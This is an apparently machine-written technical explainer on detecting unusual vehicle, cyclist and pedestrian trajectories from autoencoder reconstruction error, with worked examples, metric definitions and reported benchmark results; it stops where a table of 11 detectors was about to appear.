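# Detecting Anomalous Road-User Trajectories from Autoencoder Reconstruction Error, and Setting the Alarm Threshold

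## What is an anomalous trajectory, and why look for one without labels?

Trajectory anomaly detection is the search for road users who move in ways that ordinary traffic does not. It matters most for automated vehicles, whose software must predict what nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will do next and may predict badly when one of them behaves oddly. One common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. Engineers train it on recordings of ordinary driving. They then treat a large error in rebuilding a new movement as a sign that the movement is unusual, and they choose an error threshold above which the system raises an alarm.

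### From sensor data to windows

A car's sensors deliver images and clouds of laser points many times a second, but the raw data doesn't show which points belong to the same cyclist from one moment to the next. A tracker makes that connection. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019) described a simple one in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*. In each frame, an object detector draws a box around every road user, with a position, size, heading and confidence score. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's state from noisy measurements, predicts where each box from the previous frame should be now, assuming constant velocity. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the predicted boxes with the newly detected ones to minimize the total mismatch, and the tracker rejects pairs that are too far apart. It updates each matched track to a weighted average of the prediction and the detection.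 An unmatched detection becomes a new track only if the object keeps being detected over the next few frames, and the tracker keeps an unmatched track for a while in case the detector missed the object.

NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026), a model that recovers the scene around a car from camera video, still links its detections in much this way. Because it works on finished recordings, it also makes a second pass to reconnect broken tracks and uses later positions to correct earlier ones. A car on the road has no later positions to use, so its tracks will be rougher than those in a processed dataset, and a detector trained on smoothed tracks may well score them as unusual. Outright tracking errors are also a problem. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, discarded every highway scene in which a vehicle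 jumped more than 10 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart, which would mean a speed above 360 km/h.

A trajectory is the sequence of positions over time that a tracker outputs for one road agent, meaning any road user whose motion it follows. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) represents a trajectory as points (x, y), seen from above, at time steps −T+1 to 0, where 0 is the present and T is the number of steps. The usual rate is ten steps a second.

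Trajectories differ in length, so detectors cut them into fixed-length windows and score each one. A window typically lasts one to three seconds. Wiederer and colleagues used 16 positions, or 1.6 seconds, and slid the window forward one step at a time, which gave a new score every tenth of a second once the first window was full. At 50 km/h a car covers about 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, which is usually less than a whole lane change. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt and colleagues, 2025) used six-second windows, each starting three seconds after the last. A longer window covers more of a slow manoeuvre, but a detector that needs most of the manoeuvre in the window will also respond later.

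### What counts as anomalous

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, the anomalies are all points x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is some small number. This definition does not take danger into account. Someone driving at 20 km/h on an empty road is anomalous but mostly harmless, while tailgating may be too common on some motorways to count as an anomaly. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, makes the same point about surveillance cameras, for which the standard test footage counts a bicycle on a footpath as an anomaly.

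For traffic, a useful way to sort anomalies is by what one has to know to recognise them. Wiederer and colleagues did this for 13 types of abnormal driving:

- Staggering shows in the agent's own path.
- Tailgating does not, since the following car may move perfectly smoothly, and only the gap to the car ahead gives it away.
- Leaving the road is abnormal in relation to the map, as are a cancelled turn and a last-minute one.
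- A wrong-way driver is abnormal in relation to both the map and the oncoming traffic.

Some trajectories are hard to classify. A driver may swerve because of another agent or for an unrelated reason. An aggressive cut across the road and a normal lane change can also follow nearly the same path and differ in how much room the driver leaves others.

Ruff and colleagues would call most of these contextual anomalies, meaning ordinary values in the wrong setting, like a freezing day in the Amazon. Staggering is closer to what they call a group anomaly. Each position of a staggering car may be normal and only the sequence odd, which is why detectors score windows instead of single points.

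### Why labels are scarce, and what "unsupervised" means

With enough labelled examples, one could train an ordinary classifier to tell normal driving from abnormal. Hardly anyone has enough, because abnormal driving is rare and somebody would have to watch many hours of recordings to find a little of it. In *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving*, Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2021) ruled out staging it because that would endanger the actors' lives, and had people drive the manoeuvres in a simulator instead. For the 2022 benchmark, a person steered one simulated car through replays of real traffic, in which the other drivers could not react. This produced 1,412 abnormal time steps, or less than two and a half minutes of driving, compared with more than 200,000 unlabelled training sequences.

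More money and simulator time would ease that shortage, but someone would still have to choose which anomalies to simulate. Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi (2025), in *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning*, point out that no training set can contain every kind of anomaly, because the category includes events that have never happened before. A classifier trained on 13 types of bad driving cannot be expected to recognise a fourteenth. Le and colleagues had the same difficulty when testing their detector. They wrote rules, such as a large change of speed on a wet or snow-covered road, and treated every match as a stand-in anomaly. They concede that the rules do not cover all real anomalies. Agreement with such rules is weak evidence about the anomalies nobody thought to write down, which are the main reason for using a learned detector.

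The usual approach is to model normal driving and treat departures from it as suspect. Most papers call this "unsupervised". Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues object that training only on normal recordings requires someone to have already separated normal from abnormal, which is a form of labeling. They call such methods semi-supervised and reserve "unsupervised" for methods that accept training data with unknown anomalies mixed in.

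Traffic research falls between the two. Wiederer and colleagues trained on a public dataset of recorded driving without any anomaly labels, and they note that some such datasets include a few near-collisions. So in this field, "normal data" usually means recorded driving that is assumed to contain few if any anomalies.

The assumption matters because a large enough autoencoder can learn to rebuild the anomalies in its training data. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested a remedy on ten security and telemetry datasets. They tracked how closely an autoencoder's output resembled each training item during the early rounds of training, and removed the items for which this similarity changed differently than for most others. The F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are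 correct, rose by 11.2% on average across eight detectors. It is unclear whether this would work for driving data. A cleaning step that removes rare trajectories would probably remove U-turns and three-point turns, and the detector would then raise alarms at them.

### Alarms on the road and searches through recordings

Some detectors run in a moving car and must decide immediately, using only what has happened so far. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitor prediction error, the distance between where the car's software forecast an agent would go and where it went. They judge their monitor by how late its alarms come and how often they are false. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a snow-covered intersection, which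 is out-of-distribution (OOD) because grip, visibility and other drivers' behaviour all differ from the forecasting model's training data.

Other detectors search recordings for scenes worth studying or replaying in simulation. Le and colleagues had 100 hours of test drives on European roads, or roughly 120,000 windows at one every three seconds. That is too many to watch, so they compared the 100 highest-scoring windows with randomly chosen normal ones. Lyu and colleagues scored 28,982 five-second highway scenes and used an outlier detector to flag 10%, 15% or 20% of them. The ranking barely changed between these settings, so the percentage mainly affected how many of the top-ranked scenes to review.

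A false alarm in a search wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, but in a moving car it may cause needless braking. A search also doesn't need a threshold fixed in advance, since reviewers can start at the top and stop when the results are no longer interesting, whereas a monitor in a car needs its threshold set before the drive begins.

### Counting the errors

The table gives invented counts for a detector that has scored 10,000 windows at one fixed threshold.

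| | Anomalous | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, often called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of anomalous windows that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of normal windows that the detector flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged windows that are anomalous, here 80 of 575, or about 14%. The base rate is the share of all windows that are anomalous, here 1%.

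A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate may sound respectable, and yet about six in seven of its alarms are false. The base rate is responsible. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate,

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

If anomalies make up one window in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the same detector's precision falls from 14% to under 2%.

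All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the most common single measure in this literature. It equals the share of all anomaly–normal pairs in which the anomaly has the higher score, and *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) computes it this way. Suppose three anomalous windows score 9, 6 and 2, and four normal ones score 5, 4, 3 and 1. The anomaly scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scoring gives 50% on average.

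McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUROC also equals one minus the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at each anomaly's score in turn. In the example, thresholds of 9 and 6 flag no normal windows, and a threshold of 2 flags three of the four, so the average is 25% and the AUROC is again 75%. A monitor that flagged three quarters of ordinary traffic would be unusable in a car, yet the threshold of 2 accounts for all 25 points missing from the score.

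If the three anomalies instead score 9, 8 and 7, and the normal windows score 10, 3, 2 and 1, the AUROC is still 75%. But a threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm now catches none of the anomalies, whereas with the earlier scores it caught two of the three. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents independence from any single threshold as an advantage of such measures, and it is one for comparing models in the abstract. But AUROC doesn't choose a threshold or show how a detector will behave at the one somebody eventually picks. Rashidi's surveillance detectors had an average AUROC of about 70% when trained and tested on footage from the same dataset. At the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, they raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour, or about seven a second.

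The precision–recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, and the area under it is called AUPRC or AUPR. It also averages over thresholds. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the base rate because precision does. A detector that scores at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 30% is only slightly better than random if a quarter of the test windows are anomalous, but far better than random if one in a thousand is.

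Wiederer and colleagues made AUPRC the main measure of the 2022 benchmark because anomalies are the minority class. McDermott and colleagues reject that argument. They show that AUROC counts all false alarms equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking, and they conclude that the choice should depend on the use, not on how rare the anomalies are. By that reasoning, AUPRC suits a search through recordings, where people review the top-ranked results first. It suits a monitor less well if, as Wiederer and colleagues hold, a miss in traffic is worse than a false alarm.

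Some evaluations also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for reinforcement-learning agents, found that in harder cases, choosing a detector by this rate gave a different result from choosing by AUROC. But finding that threshold requires labelled anomalies, and a carmaker setting an alarm for real traffic will seldom have enough of them.

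## How does an autoencoder turn a trajectory into an anomaly score?

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a window into a short list of numbers called the latent representation, and a decoder, which turns that list back into a window. In the basic method, the anomaly score is the mean squared distance between the original and rebuilt windows. Some of the steps before this calculation can change the score as much as the choice of network does.

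### From a window to a number

If each window holds T positions and starts s positions after the previous one, a trajectory of L positions gives (L − T)/s + 1 windows, rounded down. In *Road User Abnormal Trajectory Detection using a Deep Autoencoder*, Roy and Bilodeau (2018) used T = 31 and s = 10 for pedestrians, cars and bicycles filmed at city intersections, so a trajectory of 100 positions gives seven windows.

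The same lane change has different coordinates on every street, so most detectors next express the window relative to the agent. In the 2022 benchmark, Wiederer and colleagues put the agent's present position at the origin and point the x-axis the way it is heading:

s̃ₜ = R(−θ)(sₜ − s₀),

where sₜ is the position at step t, s₀ the present position, θ the heading and R(−θ) a rotation by −θ. They compute θ from the last two positions, which is fragile for slow agents. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2022), in *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models*, estimated the measurement noise in Argoverse 1, the city-driving dataset on which the benchmark rests. The standard deviation of a vehicle's measured distance was about 13 cm at a range of 10 metres and 25 cm at 40 metres. A car creeping along at 1 m/s moves only 10 cm between frames, so its computed heading may be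 mostly noise.

The 2021 detector of Wiederer and colleagues uses only the displacement from each position to the next. The network therefore has no information about the agent's location, and a wrong-way driver's smooth path becomes hard to distinguish from other drivers' paths. They suggest that adding absolute coordinates could help detect wrong-way driving. Roy and Bilodeau kept absolute positions, which lets a network learn where in an intersection cars normally drive but ties the network to one camera.

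Engineers then scale the inputs because neural networks train poorly on numbers of very different sizes. Roy and Bilodeau map every input to the range 0 to 1 with (x − min)/(max − min). Lyu and colleagues subtract the training mean and divide by the standard deviation.

Write x for the scaled window. The encoder e computes the latent representation z = e(x), and the decoder d computes the rebuilt window x̂ = d(z). Training adjusts the weights of both to make the average error on normal windows as small as possible. The score of a new window is

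A(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖²,

where ŝₜ is the rebuilt position at step t and the sum runs over all T steps. The method rests on the assumption that an autoencoder trained on normal windows will rebuild other normal windows better than anomalous ones. That can fail: Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild anomalies far from its training data.

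The formula varies between papers. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, use a "smooth L1" error, which is half the squared error when the error is below 1 and the error minus a half above that. An error of 3 then counts as 2.5, compared with 9 if it were squared, so one badly reconstructed position has less influence on the score. Demetriou, Alfsvg and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories*, convert each trajectory's error l into exp(l − l_max), where l_max is the largest error in the dataset. They call the result the probability of being an outlier. It runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't a probability in the usual sense, because adding a trajectory with an error above l_max lowers the score of every other trajectory.

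### A worked example

The simplest compressor has no network. It keeps a window's first and last positions and fills in the rest at even spacing on the straight line between them. Wiederer and colleagues call this linear temporal interpolation and use it as a baseline. For example, a window might have five positions half a second apart, with the x-axis along the road and the origin at the first position. The compressor keeps four of its ten coordinates.

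| Car | Actual positions, forward (m) | Actual positions, sideways (m) | Rebuilt positions, forward (m) | Squared distances (m²) | Score (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 10 m/s | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Swerving | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0, 0.8, 1.5, 0.8, 0 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0, 0.64, 2.25, 0.64, 0 | 0.71 |
| Braking | 0, 5, 9, 11, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0, 4, 9, 4, 0 | 3.4 |

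The reconstructed sideways positions are all 0. The swerve scores (0.64 + 2.25 + 0.64)/5 = 0.71 square metres and the braking scores (4 + 9 + 4)/5 = 3.4. A car stopping for a red light scores almost five times as high as one that lurches a metre and a half to the side and back, because the score measures only departure from steady motion. The braking here is firm, but gentler braking at a steady 3 m/s² would still score 0.96, more than the swerve.

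Scaling the coordinates can reverse the order of the scores. Suppose normal windows span 20 metres forwards and 4 metres sideways, and the engineer divides each coordinate by its span. The swerve then scores 0.71/16 = 0.044 and the braking 3.4/400 = 0.0085, so the swerve now scores about five times as high as the braking, although the cars' movements and the compressor are unchanged. Scores and thresholds are therefore not comparable between detectors that scale the coordinates differently.

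### Learning which numbers to keep

The parabola in time that best fits the five positions takes six numbers instead of four, three for each direction. It lowers the braking score from 3.4 to about 0.011, as desired, but it also lowers the swerve score from 0.71 to about 0.019, so both cars now look normal.

The extra numbers help more if they are used only where normal driving needs them. Fitting a parabola to the forward motion and keeping the straight line for the sideways motion takes five numbers. The braking then scores 0.011, while the swerve still scores 0.71. But this compressor would also flag every car going round a bend, so it needs a way to represent bends and every other ordinary manoeuvre. Training an autoencoder automates the search for such a compressor.

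Ordinary motion compresses well. Yao and colleagues fitted polynomials to recorded trajectories and chose the degree with a criterion that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. For three-second vehicle trajectories in two large datasets, the best degree was 4 or 5, so 10 or 12 numbers could replace roughly 60 coordinates. The average error was under 2 cm along the direction of travel and about half a centimetre across it. Cyclist and pedestrian trajectories needed similar degrees.

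Polynomials are a fixed family of shapes. *EigenTrajectory* (2023), a method for forecasting pedestrian paths, instead finds its shapes in the data with a singular value decomposition, which extracts the directions in which the data varies most. It describes each path as a weighted sum of k typical paths, with k = 6 in one illustration, and stores the weights as the compressed version. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error would learn to rebuild the same set of paths. A neural autoencoder adds nonlinear layers, so the paths it can rebuild need not be weighted sums of a few fixed ones.

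### The networks, and what each can represent

Roy and Bilodeau used the simplest kind of autoencoder, a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. Its input is 125 numbers: a code for the type of road user, followed by two position coordinates and two velocity components at each of 31 steps. The first layer expands the input to 128 numbers, the next layers reduce it to 64, 32, 16 and finally 8, and the decoder expands it again. Because the input includes the type, the network can in principle learn that a path normal for a pedestrian is abnormal for a car. However, the type code is crude because it assigns 0 to pedestrians, 1 to cars and 2 to bicycles, which places cars midway between pedestrians and bicycles.

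Their four videos contained only 95 road users, so they made 50 copies of each trajectory with small random shifts in position. This also trains the network to treat small jitter as normal. The final layer can output only values between 0 and 1, so if the scaling limits come from the training data, the network cannot exactly reconstruct a position outside the training range.

A fully connected network needs windows of a fixed length, but a recurrent network can handle varying lengths because it processes one position at a time, updating an internal state as it goes. The usual version is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has learned gates that control what the state keeps and what it drops. The state after the last position serves as the latent representation, and a second recurrent network turns it back into a sequence of positions. Li, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a detector for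 vehicle trajectories this way in *RETAD*. Demetriou and colleagues trained an LSTM autoencoder on cut-ins recorded by Volvo test cars, three- to seven-second maneuvers in which another vehicle overtakes from the left lane and moves in ahead. They grouped trajectories of equal length for training, and they needed another small network to estimate a trajectory's length when rebuilding it from its latent representation alone.

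Both designs can represent one agent's path and nothing else. To include other traffic, the 2021 detector of Wiederer and colleagues uses a spatio-temporal graph autoencoder. At every time step, each agent is a node whose features are its displacement v since the previous step. The strength of the link between agents i and j is

eᵢⱼ = 1/‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖, or 0 if the two displacements are equal.

These strengths form a matrix A. The network adds the identity matrix to A, so that each agent also keeps its own features, and normalises the result. It then replaces each agent's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features, multiplied by learned weights. A second layer combines each agent's features across neighbouring time steps.

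The formula for eᵢⱼ links agents by how similarly they move, regardless of how close together they are. At ten steps a second, two cars travelling the same way at 10 and 9 m/s have displacements that differ by 0.1 metres, which gives a link of 10. Two cars approaching head-on at 10 m/s have displacements that differ by 2 metres, which gives a link of 0.5. But a tailgater that exactly matches the speed of the car ahead has no link to it. For the 2022 benchmark, Wiederer and colleagues based the links on distance instead.

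Their other 2022 design also includes the road. They adapted LaneGCN, a forecasting network that represents the lane map as a graph, and gave it one output that rebuilds the target agent's path. Most recent forecasting models take in neighbours and lanes through attention, which Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, describes. The network computes a query vector for the agent, and a key and a value vector for every lane segment. It compares the query with each key, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the agent's representation:

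Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D) V,

where D is the length of the key vectors. The agent can thus draw on any lane segment in the scene, near or far. Applied between all the elements of a scene, the cost grows with the square of their number, which is a problem in dense traffic.

The score may not depend on neighbours and lanes even when they are in the input, because the training error covers only the target's own path, which the network can usually rebuild without them. A tailgater's smooth path, for example, is easy to rebuild however small the gap to the vehicle ahead. This may be why the networks with context did no better on the 2022 benchmark than the one without. Wiederer and colleagues conclude that using context requires new training objectives.

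Jiao and colleagues first train a network with map and neighbour inputs to forecast trajectories, then freeze it and use its 128 output features as the autoencoder's input. Four of the ten numbers in the latent representation have an assigned meaning. Three represent lateral intention (going straight, left or right), and one represents aggressiveness, measured by time headway, the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point. The other six have no assigned meaning. An extra training error penalises the gap between the four numbers and the true intention and headway, which come from normal recordings and require no anomaly labels.

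Jiao and colleagues also train small networks, called discriminators, to tell the latent numbers from samples of a chosen distribution, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. The distribution is log-normal for headway, which fits urban traffic statistics, and Gaussian for the free numbers. A dangerously short headway therefore has a definite place in the latent representation. But the score is still the error in rebuilding the path, so headway affects the score only if it increases that error.

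Diffusion models don't use a short latent representation. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues list DiffTAD, a diffusion model for vehicles that treats detection as turning a noisy trajectory back into a normal one. In the standard formulation, given in Yao's dissertation, the noisy version of a trajectory x₀ is √ᾱ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, where ε is random noise and ᾱ lies between 0 and 1. A network trained on normal data removes the noise, and the distance between the original trajectory and the result can serve as the score. The amount of noise plays the same role as an autoencoder's bottleneck. If ᾱ is near 1, almost every trajectory comes back unchanged, including anomalies, while if ᾱ is near 0, the output is a normal trajectory with little relation to the input.

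### The size of the latent representation

The number of latent dimensions limits how many different movements the decoder can produce. With too few, the network reconstructs common manoeuvres such as turns or hard stops badly, so they score high. With too many, it can copy almost anything, including swerves and tracking noise.

The training error is a poor guide to the right latent size, because it usually keeps falling as the size grows. In Demetriou and colleagues' tests on cut-ins of three to seven seconds, the error on held-out data was 0.0648 with 32 latent numbers, 0.0469 with 64 and 0.0451 with 128. They chose 64, which doesn't compress three-second trajectories, since those have only about 60 coordinates. The 2021 graph autoencoder goes further, using 75 latent numbers, five per step, to represent the 30 displacement values in each agent's 15-step window.

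A larger latent representation can make an autoencoder worse at detecting anomalies. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) tested latent sizes of 4, 8 and 12 on particle physics data. Reconstruction error fell as the size increased, as expected, but the conventional autoencoder generally became worse at detecting anomalies because it began to reconstruct kinds of events it had never been trained on. This pattern isn't universal, since a spiking network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, did better with more dimensions.

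In *Learning Regularity in Skeleton Trajectories for Anomaly Detection in Videos*, Morais, Le and colleagues (2019) choose the network size using only normal data. They train a large network, record its lowest error on held-out normal data, then train progressively smaller networks and keep the smallest whose error is within 5% of the first. Applied to Demetriou and colleagues' figures, with the 128-number network as the starting point, the rule also selects 64 numbers for the longer cut-ins. For the three-to-five-second cut-ins, the 32-number network's error is 0.0633, just over the limit of 0.0631, although Demetriou and colleagues judged 32 numbers sufficient by looking at the rebuilt paths. The rule finds the smallest network that rebuilds normal driving well, but it doesn't ensure that this network rebuilds anomalies badly. Wiederer and colleagues cut the agent features of their map-reading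 network from 128 to 16 to limit what it could represent.

### Combining errors over time and over agents

A single window's score is already an average of squared errors over its positions, so a short event raises the score less in a longer window. One position 3 metres out of place adds 9/5 = 1.8 to the score of a five-position window but only 9/31 = 0.29 to that of a 31-position window.

When windows overlap, each moment falls in several of them. Morais and colleagues, who score people in surveillance video by the movement of their joints, average the errors of all the windows that contain a given moment. Wiederer and colleagues do the same for cars in the 2021 detector. Averaging smooths the score but delays the full average in live use. With 15-step windows that move one step at a time, the last window containing a given moment ends 1.4 seconds after it, so a monitor in a moving car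 would have to wait that long.

Both groups then take the maximum score over everyone in the scene. Morais and colleagues do this because the number of normal people varies, and an average would let their scores hide the abnormal one. For example, the swerving car from the worked example scores 0.71. If it shares the road with two cars that score 0.02, the mean is 0.25. With nine such cars, the mean falls to 0.09. The maximum is 0.71 in both scenes.

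However, the maximum also depends on the number of agents in the scene. If each normal agent has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a scene with 50 of them has a 39% chance of a false alarm. A single tracking error can also raise the maximum, with no averaging to reduce its effect.

Lyu and colleagues compared four ways of combining errors in motorway scenes with seven vehicles and 25 forecast steps, or 175 errors per scene. They tried the maximum, the mean, the 95th percentile and the mean of the k largest. About nine of the 175 errors lie above the 95th percentile, so one car can behave oddly for eight steps, nearly a second, and barely change that percentile. To test which score best tracked physical risk, they correlated the scene scores with standard safety measures. For the shortest time to collision, the rank correlation was −0.235 with the maximum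 and −0.085 with the mean (negative is the right direction, as less time means more risk). For harsh closing on another vehicle, it was 0.312 with the maximum and 0.088 with the mean. For sideways excursions, the mean did slightly better, at 0.156 against 0.139. The results are consistent with their inference that risky events tend to be brief spikes, but all of these correlations are weak.

### Scoring in the latent representation

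Another option is to discard the decoder after training and score the latent representation itself. Wiederer and colleagues did this in 2021 with kernel density estimation. They store the latent vectors z₁, …, zₙ of the training data and estimate the density at a new vector z as

p̂(z) ∝ Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/2h²),

where the bandwidth h sets how far each stored vector's influence reaches. A low density means that the training data contains few similar windows, so the anomaly score is the density with its sign reversed. The computation grows in proportion to the stored data. It took 6.9 milliseconds with 100,000 stored vectors and 111.5 with a million, against 0.7 for the encoder.

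The score can also be based on distance instead of density. A one-class support vector machine finds a boundary that separates most training vectors from the origin, and scores a new vector by its distance to that boundary. Deep support vector data description (DSVDD) adds a term to the training error that pulls all latent vectors towards a fixed centre c, then uses the distance ‖z − c‖ as the score.

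The straight-line compressor shows how reconstruction error and latent scores differ. Its latent representation is the first and last positions. The steady car and the swerving car start and finish at the same points, so any latent score is the same for both, and only reconstruction error distinguishes them. A car moving at a steady 60 m/s, or 216 km/h, has zero reconstruction error, but its last position is 120 metres from its first, far from anything in normal city traffic, so a latent score would pick it out. A trained encoder has the same kinds of weakness, but they are less extreme. The better approach has varied with the test. Density scores did better on Wiederer and colleagues' simulated motorway in 2021, and reconstruction error did better on their urban benchmark a year later.

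### Prediction error

Prediction error gives a third kind of score, from a forecasting model that receives only the past. Lyu and colleagues compute, for agent a at time t,

eₐ,ₜ = ‖p̂ₐ,ₜ − pₐ,ₜ‖ + 0.5·|v̂ₐ,ₜ − vₐ,ₜ|,

where p is position, v is speed and the hats mark forecasts.

The simplest forecast assumes constant velocity, estimated from the first two positions. In the worked example, it places the braking car at 10, 15 and 20 metres when the car is really at 9, 11 and 12. The mean squared distance over the five positions is (1 + 16 + 64)/5 = 16.2, compared with 3.4 for the straight line. For the swerving car, the forecast keeps drifting sideways to 3.2 metres while the car returns to its lane, which gives an error of 2.56 compared with 0.71. Both errors are larger because the forecast, unlike a reconstruction, cannot use the end of the window. A reconstruction may therefore encode the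 odd movement along with the rest of the trajectory.

Scoring by prediction error also has two drawbacks. Yao and colleagues divide forecast error into observation noise, the limits of the trajectory representation, and the failings of the forecast itself, including missing information such as the driver's intentions. A reconstruction error contains the first two, but a prediction error contains all three, so a car that turns left at a junction where most go straight can score high without doing anything unusual. The score also arrives late. Lyu and colleagues forecast 2.5 seconds ahead, and a monitor would have to wait that long to check the whole forecast.

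Some detectors combine reconstruction and forecasting. Morais and colleagues attach two decoders to one encoder, one to rebuild the T positions of the window and the other to forecast the next P, so the latent representation has to be good for both tasks. Morais and colleagues use the average of the two mean squared errors for training and scoring. *Holistic Representation Learning for Multitask Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (Stergiou, De Weerdt and Deligiannis, 2023) hides a stretch of a person's movement at the start, middle or end of the window and trains one network to fill it in. Hiding the end makes the task a forecast. If the middle is hidden, the network still has the beginning and the end, as in the straight-line example, but it cannot copy the hidden positions and has to fill the gap with movement learned from normal data.

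## How well does reconstruction error separate abnormal driving from normal driving?

Reconstruction error separates abnormal from normal driving moderately well. In the three main driving experiments, from 2021 to 2023, the best reconstruction autoencoders reached an AUROC between 77% and 83%. Two of the experiments also tested a rule that assumes constant velocity and requires no training. It beat the best autoencoder in the 2021 experiment and came within five points of it in the 2022 experiment.

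### A simulated motorway

Wiederer and colleagues built the MAAD (multi-agent anomaly detection) dataset for their 2021 graph autoencoder. In each scene, two cars share a straight, divided motorway in a simulator, each steered by a person. The 80 training scenes contain only normal driving, such as overtaking, following and passing in opposite directions. The 66 test scenes add 11 kinds of anomaly, including skidding, tailgating, leaving the road and driving the wrong way. Splitting the scenes into 15-step windows gives about 6,300 training windows and 3,100 test windows.

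The best reconstruction autoencoder reached an AUROC of 81.5%, below the 83.1% of the constant-velocity rule. A recurrent autoencoder reached 56.2%, barely better than guessing. Only kernel density scoring in the graph autoencoder's latent representation beat the rule, at 86.3%.

Two years later, *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection* (Chakraborty, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added detectors that score trajectories by prediction error on the same data. The figures for each trained detector are averages over ten training runs.

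| Detector | What it scores | AUROC (%) | AUPRC (%) | False-alarm rate at 95% detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Error of the rule | 83.1 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 56.2 | 16.9 | 84.6 |
| Graph autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 74.8 | 37.8 | 77.8 |
| Graph autoencoder | Latent density | 86.3 | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Recurrent network | Prediction error | 72.5 | 43.5 | 75.8 |
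| Recurrent network with neighbours | Prediction error | 54.2 | 14.8 | 77.1 |
| Recurrent network with neighbours and lanes | Prediction error | 87.2 | 69.0 | 64.1 |

(The graph autoencoder in the third row is a weaker variant than the one that reached 81.5%.)

The network in the last row forecasts each car's next position. Its input includes the other car and the nearby stretches of road, ahead and to either side, that the car may legally enter. The road input made the largest difference for wrong-way driving, where the AUROC was 63.2% for constant velocity, 73.2% for latent density and almost 100% for the new network. All three detected skidding well, with AUROCs of 96.9% or more. When one car pushed another aside, constant velocity (91.5%) did slightly better than the new network (88.6%).

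Forecasting alone was less dependable. The recurrent network without neighbours or lanes averaged 72.5%, but two of its ten training runs reached only about 45%, so the other eight must have averaged about 79%. Chakraborty and colleagues see its gain over the recurrent autoencoder as a hint that recurrent networks learn normal driving better by forecasting it than by reconstructing it. They may be right, but a method that fails in one run out of five is a poor basis for a safety monitor.

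All these figures probably overstate the detectors' performance somewhat. Both groups chose their detectors' settings using 20% of the labelled test data, then reported results on the whole test set. An engineer with no labelled anomalies could not tune a detector this way.

### Real city traffic with one hand-driven car

The 2022 benchmark by Wiederer and colleagues, R-U-MAAD, is much closer to real traffic. Its 205,942 training sequences are recordings from Argoverse, and training uses one random window from each. In each of the 160 test sequences, a person drives one car by keyboard through replayed traffic. Half of these sequences are normal and half contain an anomaly. Annotators watched them from above and labelled 5,695 time steps as normal and 1,412 as abnormal. They marked another 438 to be ignored because the driving was changing between normal and abnormal.

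The table shows all 11 detectors. The last six use latent scores, from either a one-class support vector machine (SVM) or DSVDD.

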